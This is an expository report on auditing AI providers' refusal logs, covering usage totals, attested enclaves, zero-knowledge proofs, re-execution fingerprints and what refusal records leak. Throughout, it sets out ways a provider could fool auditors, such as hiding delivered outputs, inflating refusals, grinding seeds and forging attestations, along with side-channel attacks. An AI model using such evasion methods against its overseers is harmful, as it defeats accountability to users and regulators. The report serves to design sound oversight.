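| Requests counted at the gateway | The number of ATTEMPT records | Requests that reach the model by another route; a delivery falsely logged as a refusal |
| Tokens or images billed | The output recorded as GENERATE | Free use, flat-rate subscriptions and internal use |
| Processor time or electricity | The work needed for all logged requests | Small omissions; requests that an input filter blocked |

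Comparing the gateway count with the log is the most direct check, but the two rarely match exactly, even at an honest provider. A user's app may resend a request after a lost connection, and one request to an agent may cause dozens of calls to the model. The auditor would need the provider to define in advance what counts as one request.

Bills are useful because a provider that wanted to hide a delivered image from both the log and the bill would have to give the image away. That might deter it from hiding a large share of its paid output, but the loss on 20 images would be trivial.

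Large numbers of unlogged requests are hard to hide from an auditor who compares processor time with the log, but the comparison is nearly useless for detecting small numbers. In the earlier example, a provider delivered 940 images and removed 20 of them from its log, along with their attempts. If each image takes 5 seconds of processor time, the log accounts for 4,600 of the 4,700 seconds used, a gap of about 2%. If the average time per image varies by 5% from day to day, the auditor couldn't tell this gap from ordinary variation. The comparison would be harder still if the processors also trained models or served other customers.

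All three totals are much stronger evidence if someone other than the provider keeps them, because a provider that keeps every total can adjust them to match. A cloud company might run the gateway, a payment firm might hold the charges, and a data centre's owner might read the electricity meter.

No published audit appears to have compared any of these totals with a log of an AI service's refusals. Researchers have tested billing audits such as CoIn and PALACE on AI output, but these audits check for inflated bills, not for logs that account for less usage than was billed.

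## Can hardware or a mathematical proof show that the refusal rule really ran?

A provider can write anything in a log, and even accurate totals don't show whether the declared filter ran on a particular request. To learn that, an auditor needs evidence from the computation itself. Protected hardware can sign a statement of which program ran. A zero-knowledge proof can establish the result of a computation without revealing the data behind it. Someone can also run the model again and compare the results.

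| Method | What it can show | Cost | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | A known program handled this request and blocked the answer | A larger server and slower replies; much more if the model runs inside the protected area | The chip maker or cloud company, and whoever reviewed the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This model and this filter give the result "blocked" for this request | Roughly 70 to 95 times the ordinary computing time in the fastest system that hides the weights | Nobody for the computation itself, apart from standard cryptography |
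| Re-execution | A second run agrees with the provider's account | At most about one extra run per request checked | Whoever reruns the model, who also sees the content |

Nearly all the published systems are designed to let customers check answers they have received. An auditor of withheld outputs has no answer to check, so each method needs changes.

### How hardware vouches for a program

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. An outsider can find out in three steps which program ran there.

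1. Measurement: when the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it.
2. Attestation: the program hands over some data, such as a hash of its input and output. The hardware signs this data together with the measurement, using a key that the machine's user can't extract.
3. Verification: the auditor checks the signature against the hardware maker's public key, builds the program from its published source code, and confirms that its hash matches the measurement. The auditor then checks the data that the program handed over.

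*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses these steps to show that a filter ran. A public wrapper program contains the filter and controls all input to and output from a developer's AI agent. The enclave measures the wrapper first and loads the agent afterwards, so the agent's design can stay secret. The signed data is a hash of the user's request and the agent's response.

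The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time. These tests show that the software applies hashes and signatures correctly, but they don't test whether someone could break into the enclave.

Replies took 25% longer than on an ordinary server for one set of test questions and 38% longer for the other. These are rough estimates because the times varied widely from reply to reply. Creating an attestation took about 98 ms, and checking one about 5 ms. The server cost 18.5 times as much as the small one the agent would otherwise need, but still only 19 cents an hour.

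An attestation can show that the filter ran, but not that it decided correctly. The content filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content, so it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe examples. Its precision was 0.59, so about 41 of every 100 examples it flagged were harmless. Each of these mistakes could come with a valid attestation. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can study the public filter and find ways around it. The developer could also inflate the number of refusals by writing drafts that the filter is sure to block.

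The experiment also left the most important computation outside the enclave. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3 both ran on outside services that the wrapper contacted over the internet. The attestation shows that the wrapper's code was built to request a verdict from Llama Guard, but the auditor has to trust that the outside service ran the right model. If the agent had drafted a private address, both services would have handled it.

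### Attesting an answer that nobody may see

When the filter blocks a draft, the response becomes a refusal notice, and the signed hash covers the notice instead of the draft. The agent could also write an identical notice itself, without the filter blocking anything.

A more serious gap is that one version of the system lets the agent request its own attestations, which cover the response but not the request. This is tolerable for financial advice, where the response usually makes the question obvious. But refusal notices are often identical, so a provider could present one attested "I can't help with that" as evidence that it refused thousands of requests.

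An enclave designed for withheld outputs could work as follows.

1. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't pass off an old attestation as a new one.
2. The enclave decrypts the request, the model writes a draft, and the filter checks it.
3. If the filter blocks the draft, the measured program sets a flag to "blocked". It also computes a commitment to the draft.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the auditor's number, a commitment to the request, the flag and the commitment to the draft. Nothing else leaves the enclave except the refusal notice.

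The auditor could test guesses against a plain hash of the draft, so the commitment must also include a random value. Nobody can open the commitment later unless someone keeps both the draft and that value.

This attestation would support three of the five claims about a withheld output: that the system generated it, that a filter decided to block it, and that the filter was the declared one. It would also show that this run didn't deliver the draft, if the model itself runs inside the enclave and the measured program controls the only output channel. A copy of the model on another machine could still answer the same request. Nobody appears to have built or tested an enclave of this kind.

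### Testing a secret filter

The wrapper's filter has to be public so that the auditor can check its code. Many commercial filters are secret, and an outsider could not tell from the hash of a secret filter what it does. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give outsiders some information about what such a hash represents. The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and the code to score them. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Users can later check that their replies come from a model with the same hash.

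The researchers tested models, but an auditor could use the same procedure to measure a filter's recall. Later attestations of refusals would then identify a filter with a known error rate. The auditor could also send forbidden requests to a whole system and learn how often it refused, without anyone reading the replies. But if the system failed to refuse, it would generate the forbidden content, and running the test in a sealed enclave would not obviously remove the legal risk of creating illegal images.

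The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On the toxicity benchmark, the model failed to refuse and produced toxic text for 12 prompts (2.4%), compared with 13 (2.6%) for the uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. This is one of the few enclave results on refusals, but the difference is only one reply.

Running a whole model in an enclave cost far more than running a wrapper. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU, and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. The overhead of 21.7 times given in the summary of *Attestable Audits* compares an ordinary CPU, not the enclave, with the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running the model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves, but they did not test one.

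### How far to trust the hardware

An attestation is trustworthy only if the hardware that signs it is secure. Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of published attack on enclaves: side channels (2021), active attacks (2024) and memory aliasing (2025). A side channel reveals secrets through timing or other physical effects, much like the attack that inferred refusals from a neighbouring GPU. Memory aliasing makes two addresses point to the same physical memory, which can let an outsider access data that the enclave treats as private. The measurement can include the enclave's base software, so an auditor can reject attestations from a version with a known weakness.

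If one of these attacks exposes the signing key, the attacker can forge attestations of refusals that never happened. If it exposes only the enclave's memory, the attestations remain sound but the withheld content leaks. An auditor could require attestations from several makers' enclaves, so that a forger would have to break them all. But each enclave would then hold the content, so breaking any one would expose it.

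An attestation from a rented server that the AI provider can't physically access is better evidence than one from the provider's own data centre. Companies usually use enclaves to protect their data from the cloud company that rents them the server. Here the AI provider is under suspicion, and a large provider may own its servers and be able to open them up. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the declared protection of Nvidia's H100 GPU excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

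### What a proven refusal would state

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes commitments to the model's weights *W*, the filter *V*, the request *x* and the seed *s*, which determines the model's random choices. After a refusal, it adds a commitment to the draft *y*. It then proves this statement:

There exist *W*, *V*, *x*, *s* and *y* that match the five commitments, such that

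*F*(*W*, *x*, *s*) = *y*

and

*G*(*V*, *x*, *y*) = "blocked"

*F* and *G* are public procedures. A model with weights *W* uses *F* to write an answer, and the filter uses *G* to reach a verdict. The auditor sees the commitments, the verdict and the proof, but not the draft.

Each part prevents a way to cheat. Without the equation for *F*, the provider could commit to any forbidden text and truthfully prove that its filter rejects that text. The provider could also use a model that writes only forbidden text if *W* were not fixed, or a filter that blocks everything if *V* were not fixed. The user should also sign the commitment to *x*, or the provider could invent the request.

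The statement is simpler for an input filter, because no draft exists. The provider only has to prove that *G*(*V*, *x*) = "blocked", which doesn't involve the language model. For rerouted requests, a provider could also use the equation for *F* to prove what its stronger model would have written with the chosen seed, even though that model didn't run at the time.

That flexibility is also a weakness. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by an independent researcher, that this type of proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which processor ran it. The provider could calculate the record later. It could even deliver the draft to the user and then prove, truthfully, that its filter rejects it. The proof supports the claim about the rule and shows that the provider generated the draft at some point, but it does not show whether the provider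 delivered it. An enclave can do better, because the program that runs the filter can also control what leaves the machine.

### Why the seed must come first

A provider that could choose the seed afterwards could also choose the outcome. Suppose a filter misses a private address, and the user who receives it complains. The provider could then rerun the request with new seeds, looking for a draft that the filter blocks. If one seed in 50 produces such a draft, 200 attempts will find one with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The provider has to generate a proof only for the successful attempt, so the others take no more computation than ordinary answers.

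*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by deriving the seed from a random number that the user supplies. In FlashProve-Next, both sides contribute a number, but Song says the system doesn't prevent the provider from making repeated attempts with its own number.

It is safer for the provider to commit to a secret number *a* before it sees the user's number *b*. The seed is then the hash of *a* followed by *b*, so neither side can control it. The provider could still abandon a run it didn't like and report a fault. This would be harder to hide if the ATTEMPT record in the log included *b* and the commitment to *a*, because the log would then show an attempt with a fixed seed and no matching proof.

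### How a proof checks billions of steps

A language model performs too many calculations for an auditor to repeat each time. A proof system converts these calculations into equations between polynomials. The prover commits to the intermediate values, and each rule connecting them, such as "this number is the product of those two", becomes part of an equation. If any value breaks a rule, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials.

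Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so the verifier only has to compare them at a point chosen at random. Sable draws many of its points from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values. Even if the degree were 2²⁰, about a million, a false equation would pass with probability at most 2²⁰ / 2¹²⁴, or 2⁻¹⁰⁴.

The comparison reveals a little about the hidden values. A zero-knowledge system adds random masks to prevent this, but Sable does not. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights, and recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Sable is also unsuitable for withheld outputs, because each proof leaks information about the withheld text.

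The equations also require exact arithmetic. Ordinary AI services use floating-point numbers and round at every step, so the result can depend on the order of additions. Most proof systems therefore use a version of the model that works only with integers, and its answers can differ from the original's. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider that serves the floating-point model could truthfully prove that the filter rejects the integer model's draft, even though the floating-point model's draft was different and passed.

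### Proving times in late 2026

zkLLM, a leading system of 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters when *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it. Newer systems handle much larger models. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main figures. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model.

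| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of proof | Covers random sampling | Hidden from the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB | No | Weights |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | Yes | No guarantee |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | One proof in 450 seconds | 8 MiB | Yes | Weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning |

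Each system ran on a single GPU, but the speeds are not directly comparable because the GPUs differ, as does the amount of work each proof covers. Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, and checking a Sable proof takes 19 seconds on one core. A start-up called Attestable also reports 53 to 77 tokens per second, according to Infobae, but has not published its code.

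FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. That is too much for every reply but manageable for an audit. If an auditor picked one refusal in 1,000 at random for the provider to prove, the proofs would add about 7% to the GPU time spent on refused requests, assuming each proof took 72 times as long as normal processing. The filter would add more, because it is often a language model too and needs its own proof.

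None of these systems has proved a refusal. To check a FlashProve proof, the verifier needs the prompt and the reply, so the draft would have to become a hidden input to the statement being proved. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the system checks only one generated token per request in its main benchmark. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, adds that under this setting a reply cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply. An auditor therefore could not use it to show that a filter had cut off an address after the street name.

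The difference between integer and floating-point models is also large in practice. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position, although Anthropic's researchers scored these replies without running the full proof. Even so, a provider would probably have to serve the integer model to prove its actual refusals.

FlashProve-Next comes closer to what an auditor needs. It keeps hidden reasoning from the verifier, works with the provider's ordinary floating-point model and allows for rounding. Its first version does not cover separate filters, though Song suggests that a provider could commit to a filter as a second model.

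To save time, FlashProve-Next checks only a random sample of the computation. If a fraction *σ* of it is wrong, the chance of catching at least one error follows the same formula as for test requests. Because the provider can retry in secret, Song allows for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the overall chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt may succeed with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴. That takes about 105 samples from each of three groups when *σ* = 0.5, and 691 when *σ* = 0.1.

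At the default setting of 0.5, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply without detection. That may be acceptable for catching a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for verifying a refusal, where a few altered words in the draft could change the filter's verdict. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only a sample of the computation, and its result for a 70-billion-parameter model comes from a single run.

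A missing proof is also ambiguous. An honest provider may be unable to produce one because its floating-point answer differed too much from the integer model's. Song shows that such failures depend on hidden values inside the model, so repeated failures can leak information. The auditor would need to know how often honest providers fail to produce a proof before treating a missing one as a sign of cheating.

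### Running the model again

Re-execution takes less computation because it uses the model itself. Someone with the weights runs the request and the provider's answer through the model and checks that the answer is consistent with what the model would produce. The model can process a finished text in parallel, often three to five times faster than it can write one.

In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last layer for every 32 tokens as the model generates text. The verifier recomputes the values and allows for small rounding differences. In its developers' own tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used it to check computers that strangers had contributed to a training project, and reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

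Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), however, report in *DiFR* that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. They also point out that a fingerprint only shows that the model could have processed a text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could paste a forbidden text into the model and present the resulting fingerprint as evidence of a blocked draft.

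Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap with a shared seed. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*. The seed supplies a random number *gᵢ*, and *T* is the temperature. The model then picks the token with the highest value of

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*

The verifier recomputes these values and subtracts the *z* of the provider's token from the highest *z*. If the tokens match, the difference is zero. A difference of 0.02 is probably a rounding error, while a difference of 5 suggests that the provider used another model, seed or text. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Given 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999 (the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample scores as more suspicious than an honest one). As with a zero-knowledge proof, the provider must not be able to choose the seed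 afterwards.

None of these results comes from refusals, and the method needs the text that the auditor isn't allowed to see. The auditor can't avoid this by regenerating the draft from the same request and seed. If each token matched with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all 500 tokens of a draft would match only about once in 24,000 runs, and the two texts could become completely different after the first mismatch. A regenerated draft would also put new forbidden content on the auditor's computer. The provider therefore has to hand over its own draft.

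The auditor could instead do the rerun inside an enclave. The provider would encrypt the weights, request, seed and draft and send them to the enclave. A public program there would run the comparison and the filter, then release only whether the draft matched the model and whether the filter blocked it. The auditor could then check a secret model without seeing its weights or the draft, using roughly as much computation as running the model once in an enclave.

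The auditor would again have to trust the hardware, and the provider would still supply the inputs. If the provider sent a different request along with a draft generated from it, both results would be correct but would concern the wrong conversation. The enclave should therefore also check the request and seed against commitments the provider made when the request arrived.

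## How much does the record of a refusal reveal about what was withheld?

An enclave that releases only the word "blocked" still reveals that the filter objected to the draft. A log that lists a category and a score for each refusal reveals more. The evidence that lets an auditor check a refusal can therefore also help someone work out what the system withheld. Most of the theory of these leaks comes from research on databases and eavesdropping, but a few recent studies have found leaks in actual refusals.

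### Why a denial can give away the answer

Some databases hold private numbers and answer only summary questions about them, such as a total or a maximum. A filter, which database researchers call an auditor, checks each question and denies it if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose someone's number. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that the denials can themselves expose the numbers.

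Suppose a database holds five values. Someone asks for the maximum of all five and gets 10, then asks for the maximum of the first four. If that is also 10, the program can answer safely, because the fifth value could be anything up to 10. If it is lower, answering would reveal that the fifth value is 10, so the program refuses. But the person can infer the same thing from the refusal, because the program refuses only when the first four values are all below 10.

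A denial can also reveal more once a later question is answered. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, repeat an example from Nissim with three values between 0 and 100. The program denies any question whose answer would locate a value to within about one unit. Someone asks for the sum of the first two values and is denied. Only an extreme sum could locate them so closely, so both must be near 0 or both near 100. The person then asks for the sum of the second and third values and gets the answer 50, which rules out a second value near 100. The first two values must therefore lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50. Without the earlier denial, the answer of 50 would have revealed very little.

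Kenthapadi and colleagues solve this by making the decision simulatable, meaning that the observer could have predicted it from what they already knew. A decision is simulatable if a simulator that has the earlier questions and answers and the new question, but not the data, would reach the same decision. In the example with five values, the program would have to deny the question about the maximum of the first four whatever the data, because at least one possible answer would expose the fifth value, so the denial reveals nothing. The drawback is that the program also denies the question when the true answer is a harmless 10. The journal version of the paper is titled *Denials leak information* (2013).

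*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an alternative in which the program calculates everything each denial reveals and accounts for it when deciding later questions. That works for a database of numbers, where a program can calculate which values remain possible. It would be much harder for a chatbot, because nobody can list all the drafts a model might have written.

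### Decided from the prompt or from the draft

An input filter reads only the prompt, so anyone who knows the prompt and the filter's rule can predict the decision. The refusal therefore gives them no new information about what the model would have written. This is still true if the filter's decision is partly random, provided the randomness doesn't depend on the draft. But an observer who doesn't know the prompt learns from the refusal that it was of a kind the filter blocks.

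An output filter's decision depends on the draft, so it must reveal something about it. Suppose the filter blocks 5% of drafts and always gives the same verdict on the same draft. A block then carries log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.32 bits, and a pass carries log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits. The average per decision is

0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07 ≈ 0.29 bits

That average is low because most drafts pass. An observer who sees a block learns the full 4.32 bits, enough to rule out drafts with a combined probability of 95%.

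The 5% must also be the rate for the prompt in question. If a prompt openly asks for a private address, the filter might block 99% of the drafts, and a block would reveal only about 0.01 bits of new information. If a prompt looks harmless and the filter blocks one draft in a thousand, a block reveals about 10 bits. Surprising refusals therefore reveal the most, and they are the ones an auditor is likely to want to examine.

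A provider that proves its output filter caught a draft reveals at least that the draft existed and that the filter flagged it. A provider can prove that an input filter stopped a request without revealing anything about a draft, because the model never wrote one.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a filter judged the prompt or the answer. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial language model, found some evidence on this question in real refusals by Anthropic's Claude. The researchers sent prompts in two layouts, with the same forty digits and the same answers in each. None of the compact versions led to a refusal, but 44% of the versions with spaces between the digits did. A filter that judged only the answers should have treated both layouts alike, so the prompt probably decided the outcome. The researchers call this an indication, not proof.

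### Refusals that repeat the secret

These calculations assume that an observer sees only the decision. In practice a refusal comes with text, which can reveal far more. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports a test in which researchers tried to make a model reveal a protected value in its context. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of the 895 trials they counted, and in 27 of those 52 the model quoted the value while refusing the request. For example, a reply such as "I can't confirm that she lives at 12 Mill Lane" refuses the request but reveals the full address.

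Most of the leaks came from a few of the nine configurations, and three configurations never leaked, so the overall rate is weak evidence about language models in general. But an auditor who counts refusal labels would have recorded all 27 leaks as cases where the system withheld the value. A fixed notice written in advance would prevent this kind of leak.

Blocked replies can also include part of the answer. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models simulate software environments and other settings, recorded 3,696 refusals, all by four Claude models. The researchers identified refusals by the stop reason, not the text, and 24 of them (0.65%) came with partial text.

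A leak is harder to recognise when it comes from numbers attached to a refusal. One test in *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) has a model score sixteen possible answers, one of which is secret, and the option "withhold". A model can correctly choose "withhold" and still score the secret answer highest of the sixteen, so anyone who sees all the scores can identify it. A filter's log could leak in the same way if it listed a score for every category instead of only the one that led to the block.

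### How much can a record help a guesser?

A record with *m* possible values raises the chance of guessing the withheld content at most *m*-fold. Suppose that without the record, the best single guess is right with probability *p*. Someone who will see the record can prepare one guess for each possible value. Each of those guesses is right with probability at most *p*, so the chance that any of them is right is at most *m* × *p*.

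Min-entropy expresses the same limit in bits. The min-entropy of the content is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of the most likely content. For the town with 20,000 equally likely addresses, it is again about 14.3 bits. If the most likely address has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, the min-entropy is only 4 bits, however many other addresses are possible. A record with *m* possible values lowers the min-entropy by at most log₂ *m* bits on average. A rare value can lower it further in a particular case, just as a rare block carries more than 0.29 bits.

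The optional fields in Kamimura's draft standard for logging refusals show how quickly this adds up.

| Field in a DENY record | Possible values | Most it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category, from the draft's example list | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Risk score with two decimals, 0.00 to 1.00 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Risk score at full 16-bit precision | 15,361 | 13.9 bits |
| Whether a human reviewer took part | 2 | 1 bit |
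| Reason in words | No fixed number | No fixed limit |

A record containing one of 11 categories and one of 101 two-decimal scores has 11 × 101 = 1,111 possible values, so it can leak at most about 10 bits. Suppose the withheld content has 40 bits of min-entropy, which means that the best guess has about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of being right. Three independent records about the same content could raise that chance to at most about 1 in 800. With four, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the chance of a correct guess.

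Four records would not necessarily expose the content, because the limit assumes that every field is as informative as possible. In practice, most blocked drafts in a category may get similar scores, and a filter that scores the same draft four times will probably give similar results. Records are more likely to add new information if several filters score the draft, or if the same secret appears in several different drafts. The calculation shows only that after four records, an auditor can't rely on the number of possible values to prove that the content is safe.

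Scores may also be more precise than two decimals. The draft's example has a score of 0.94, but its formal definition allows a 16-bit floating-point number, which has 15,361 possible values between 0 and 1. With a category and a score at full precision, the limit is about 17 bits per record, so three records could use up the 40 bits. Providers may define their own categories, and a list of 1,000 would allow about 10 bits in that field alone.

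### Guessing a prompt from its hash

A SHA-256 hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many to usefully limit what the prompt hash can leak. The prompt is protected only if it is hard to guess. Kamimura's draft requires SHA-256 or a stronger hash function but doesn't mention a salt, a secret random value that would prevent guessing.

Suppose someone obtains an image generator's log and wants to know whose pictures a user tried to alter. There might be 1,000 likely wordings and a million likely names, which makes a billion candidate prompts. A single graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in under a second. A match with a hash in the log would reveal the request, including the name of the person in the picture, and much of the withheld output, since the prompt describes the image.

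Some hashes are recognisable without any calculation. In the draft's example, the hash of an attached file begins with the same digits as the SHA-256 hash of the word "test", and the hash of the user's identity begins like that of an empty string. A long, personal prompt is much safer, because a guesser would have to reproduce every character.

Kamimura acknowledges the risk and lists three remedies:

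- Access controls limit who can search the log, but they don't protect a record once someone has copied it. An auditor who receives a bundle of records can test guesses against them at leisure.
- Rate limits slow down people who have to ask the log's operator whether a hash is present. Anyone who already has the hashes does the guessing on their own computer, where no limit applies.
- Time-limited retention reduces the number of hashes that a thief could steal. But the draft also advises providers to keep records for at least six months, or for more than five years in deployments that need the most accountability.

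A secret salt is much stronger than any of these. With a random 128-bit salt for each record, a guesser would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for every candidate prompt, which would take about 10²² years at a billion hashes a second.

The salt makes it harder for auditors, as well as thieves, to search the log. If each record has its own salt, a court looking up Offlimits' prompt would need the provider to supply the right one, and the provider could say that it had no matching record. One compromise is to use a single secret key for the whole log and give it to an independent party, which could search for a prompt on the court's behalf. But identical prompts would then have identical hashes, so readers of the log could tell when someone repeated a request, and a thief who stole the key could test guesses against every record.

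### What an eavesdropper can learn from a stream

People who monitor a network can collect evidence about a reply without access to the provider's log. *Whisper Leak* measured how well the sizes and timing of encrypted messages identify the topic of a conversation. The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the sensitive topic and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that stored copies of earlier prompts wouldn't affect the timing.

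All the replies were streamed as a series of small messages. Encryption hides the text of each message but not its size. The researchers trained programs to recognise the topic from the sequence of sizes and arrival times, and kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing. For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 100% is perfect. (The text of *Whisper Leak* puts the threshold at 98%, but fewer than 17 models reach that in its results table.) Sizes were usually more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%.

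The researchers also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could identify at least 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms (100% precision). This projection needs caution, as they acknowledge, because they never tested so large a mixture. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions and none had caused a false alarm, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.026%, by the rule of three. That would be up to 2.6 false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, compared with 0.2 correct detections if the program caught 20% of the real ones. Precision could then be as low as 7%.

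The researchers tested three defences, and each helped only partly on the models chosen for comparison.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending tokens in batches of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives less smoothly |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times as much traffic |

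These results come from versions of GPT-4o-mini, on which the defences worked less well than on most models. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streams.

*Whisper Leak* measured streamed answers, not refusals. When a provider's filter blocked one of the unrelated questions, the failed request was left out of the data. If an output filter discards a 500-token draft before the user receives any of it, the eavesdropper sees a delay and a single notice instead of 500 separate sizes. The delay may indicate roughly how long the draft was. If the eavesdropper can measure the delay only to the nearest second and it never exceeds a minute, the delay has about 60 possible values and leaks at most 5.9 bits. When a filter cuts off a stream partway through, however, the eavesdropper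 already has the sizes and times of everything sent before the cut.

### A limit on the total, and what it costs

A provider could also set a limit on how much anyone may learn from a whole series of exchanges. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define such a limit for forbidden knowledge. They start with a question that the model should not help anyone answer. If a user gives the forbidden answer a probability of *p* before an exchange and *p*′ afterwards, the leakage is

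*p*′ × log₂(*p*′ / *p*)

The first factor gives a ninefold increase more weight when it leaves the user nearly certain. A rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 is about 2.9 bits of leakage, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is only about 0.03 bits. The measure counts only forbidden answers, so a reply that makes the user more confident in a harmless answer doesn't count as a leak.

Glukhov and colleagues define information censorship as keeping a system's expected leakage below a limit *ε*, even for the most revealing prompts and for any set of prior beliefs under consideration. Over *k* exchanges, the total is at most *k* × *ε*, plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another. That term is zero if the replies are independent given what the user believed at the start.

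A provider can meet the limit of *ε* bits per exchange by returning the model's reply with probability *t* and an empty reply the rest of the time. If the most revealing prompt would leak *L* bits on average without protection, the provider sets *t* = *ε* / *L*, or 1 if *L* is already below the limit. Suppose *L* is 2 bits and the provider allows 0.1 bits in total over 20 exchanges, with no extra term. Then *ε* is 0.005 and *t* is 0.0025, so the system answers only one request in 400.

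Honest users get the same treatment, so if an empty reply is useless to them, the system's usefulness also falls to 1/400 of what it was. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general limit for every method of information censorship. The system can remain very useful only if what honest users want to know is sufficiently different from the forbidden knowledge, or if its replies make people more confident in permitted answers. The system will therefore be much less useful to a chemistry student whose questions overlap with a poisoner's.

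The empty replies in this method reveal nothing about the draft, because the system sends them at random, regardless of the draft. This makes them simulatable, but also poor evidence that the system follows a rule about content. In the matched-pair test, a system that used this method on every request would refuse the private-address and business-address requests equally often, and the auditor would conclude that the trigger had no effect.

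The theorems cover a model's replies but not its logs. A provider could treat a published refusal record as one more reply and count its leakage towards the same total, since the record also changes what readers believe. The provider would first have to estimate *L*, which means finding the most revealing prompt or record among all possible ones. Removing information from the record is easier in practice.

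### What an auditor loses when records reveal less

The simplest change is to make the fields coarser. A provider could replace the two-decimal score with "low", "medium" or "high" and merge the 11 risk categories into three. A record would then have nine possible combinations instead of 1,111, and could leak at most 3.2 bits instead of 10. Even 12 independent records about the same 40-bit content could leak at most about 38 bits of it. But the auditor might not be able to tell whether the system refused a sexual image of a child or of an adult. The records also wouldn't show that the provider had raised its blocking threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 if both scores counted as "high".

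Coarser fields can also hide a record among similar ones. *Privacy in ML and Statistics*, a set of lecture slides, describes *k*-anonymity, which replaces exact values with ranges or groups until every row in a table is identical to at least *k* − 1 others. A provider could round times to the day and merge categories until each refusal matched at least nine others. But if all ten had the same category, readers would still learn that category. The slides list *k*-anonymity among methods judged by their resistance to known attacks, rather than methods proven to resist a whole class of attacks.

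Publishing records in batches hides the exact time of each request, which could otherwise link a refusal to a user who was online at that moment. But an auditor needs records to be registered promptly, because any delay gives the provider time to leave some out. The provider could meet both needs by registering each record immediately in sealed form and opening the records to readers in a batch a day later. The auditor would then have to wait a day to investigate an incident, and the log's operator would still see when each record arrived.

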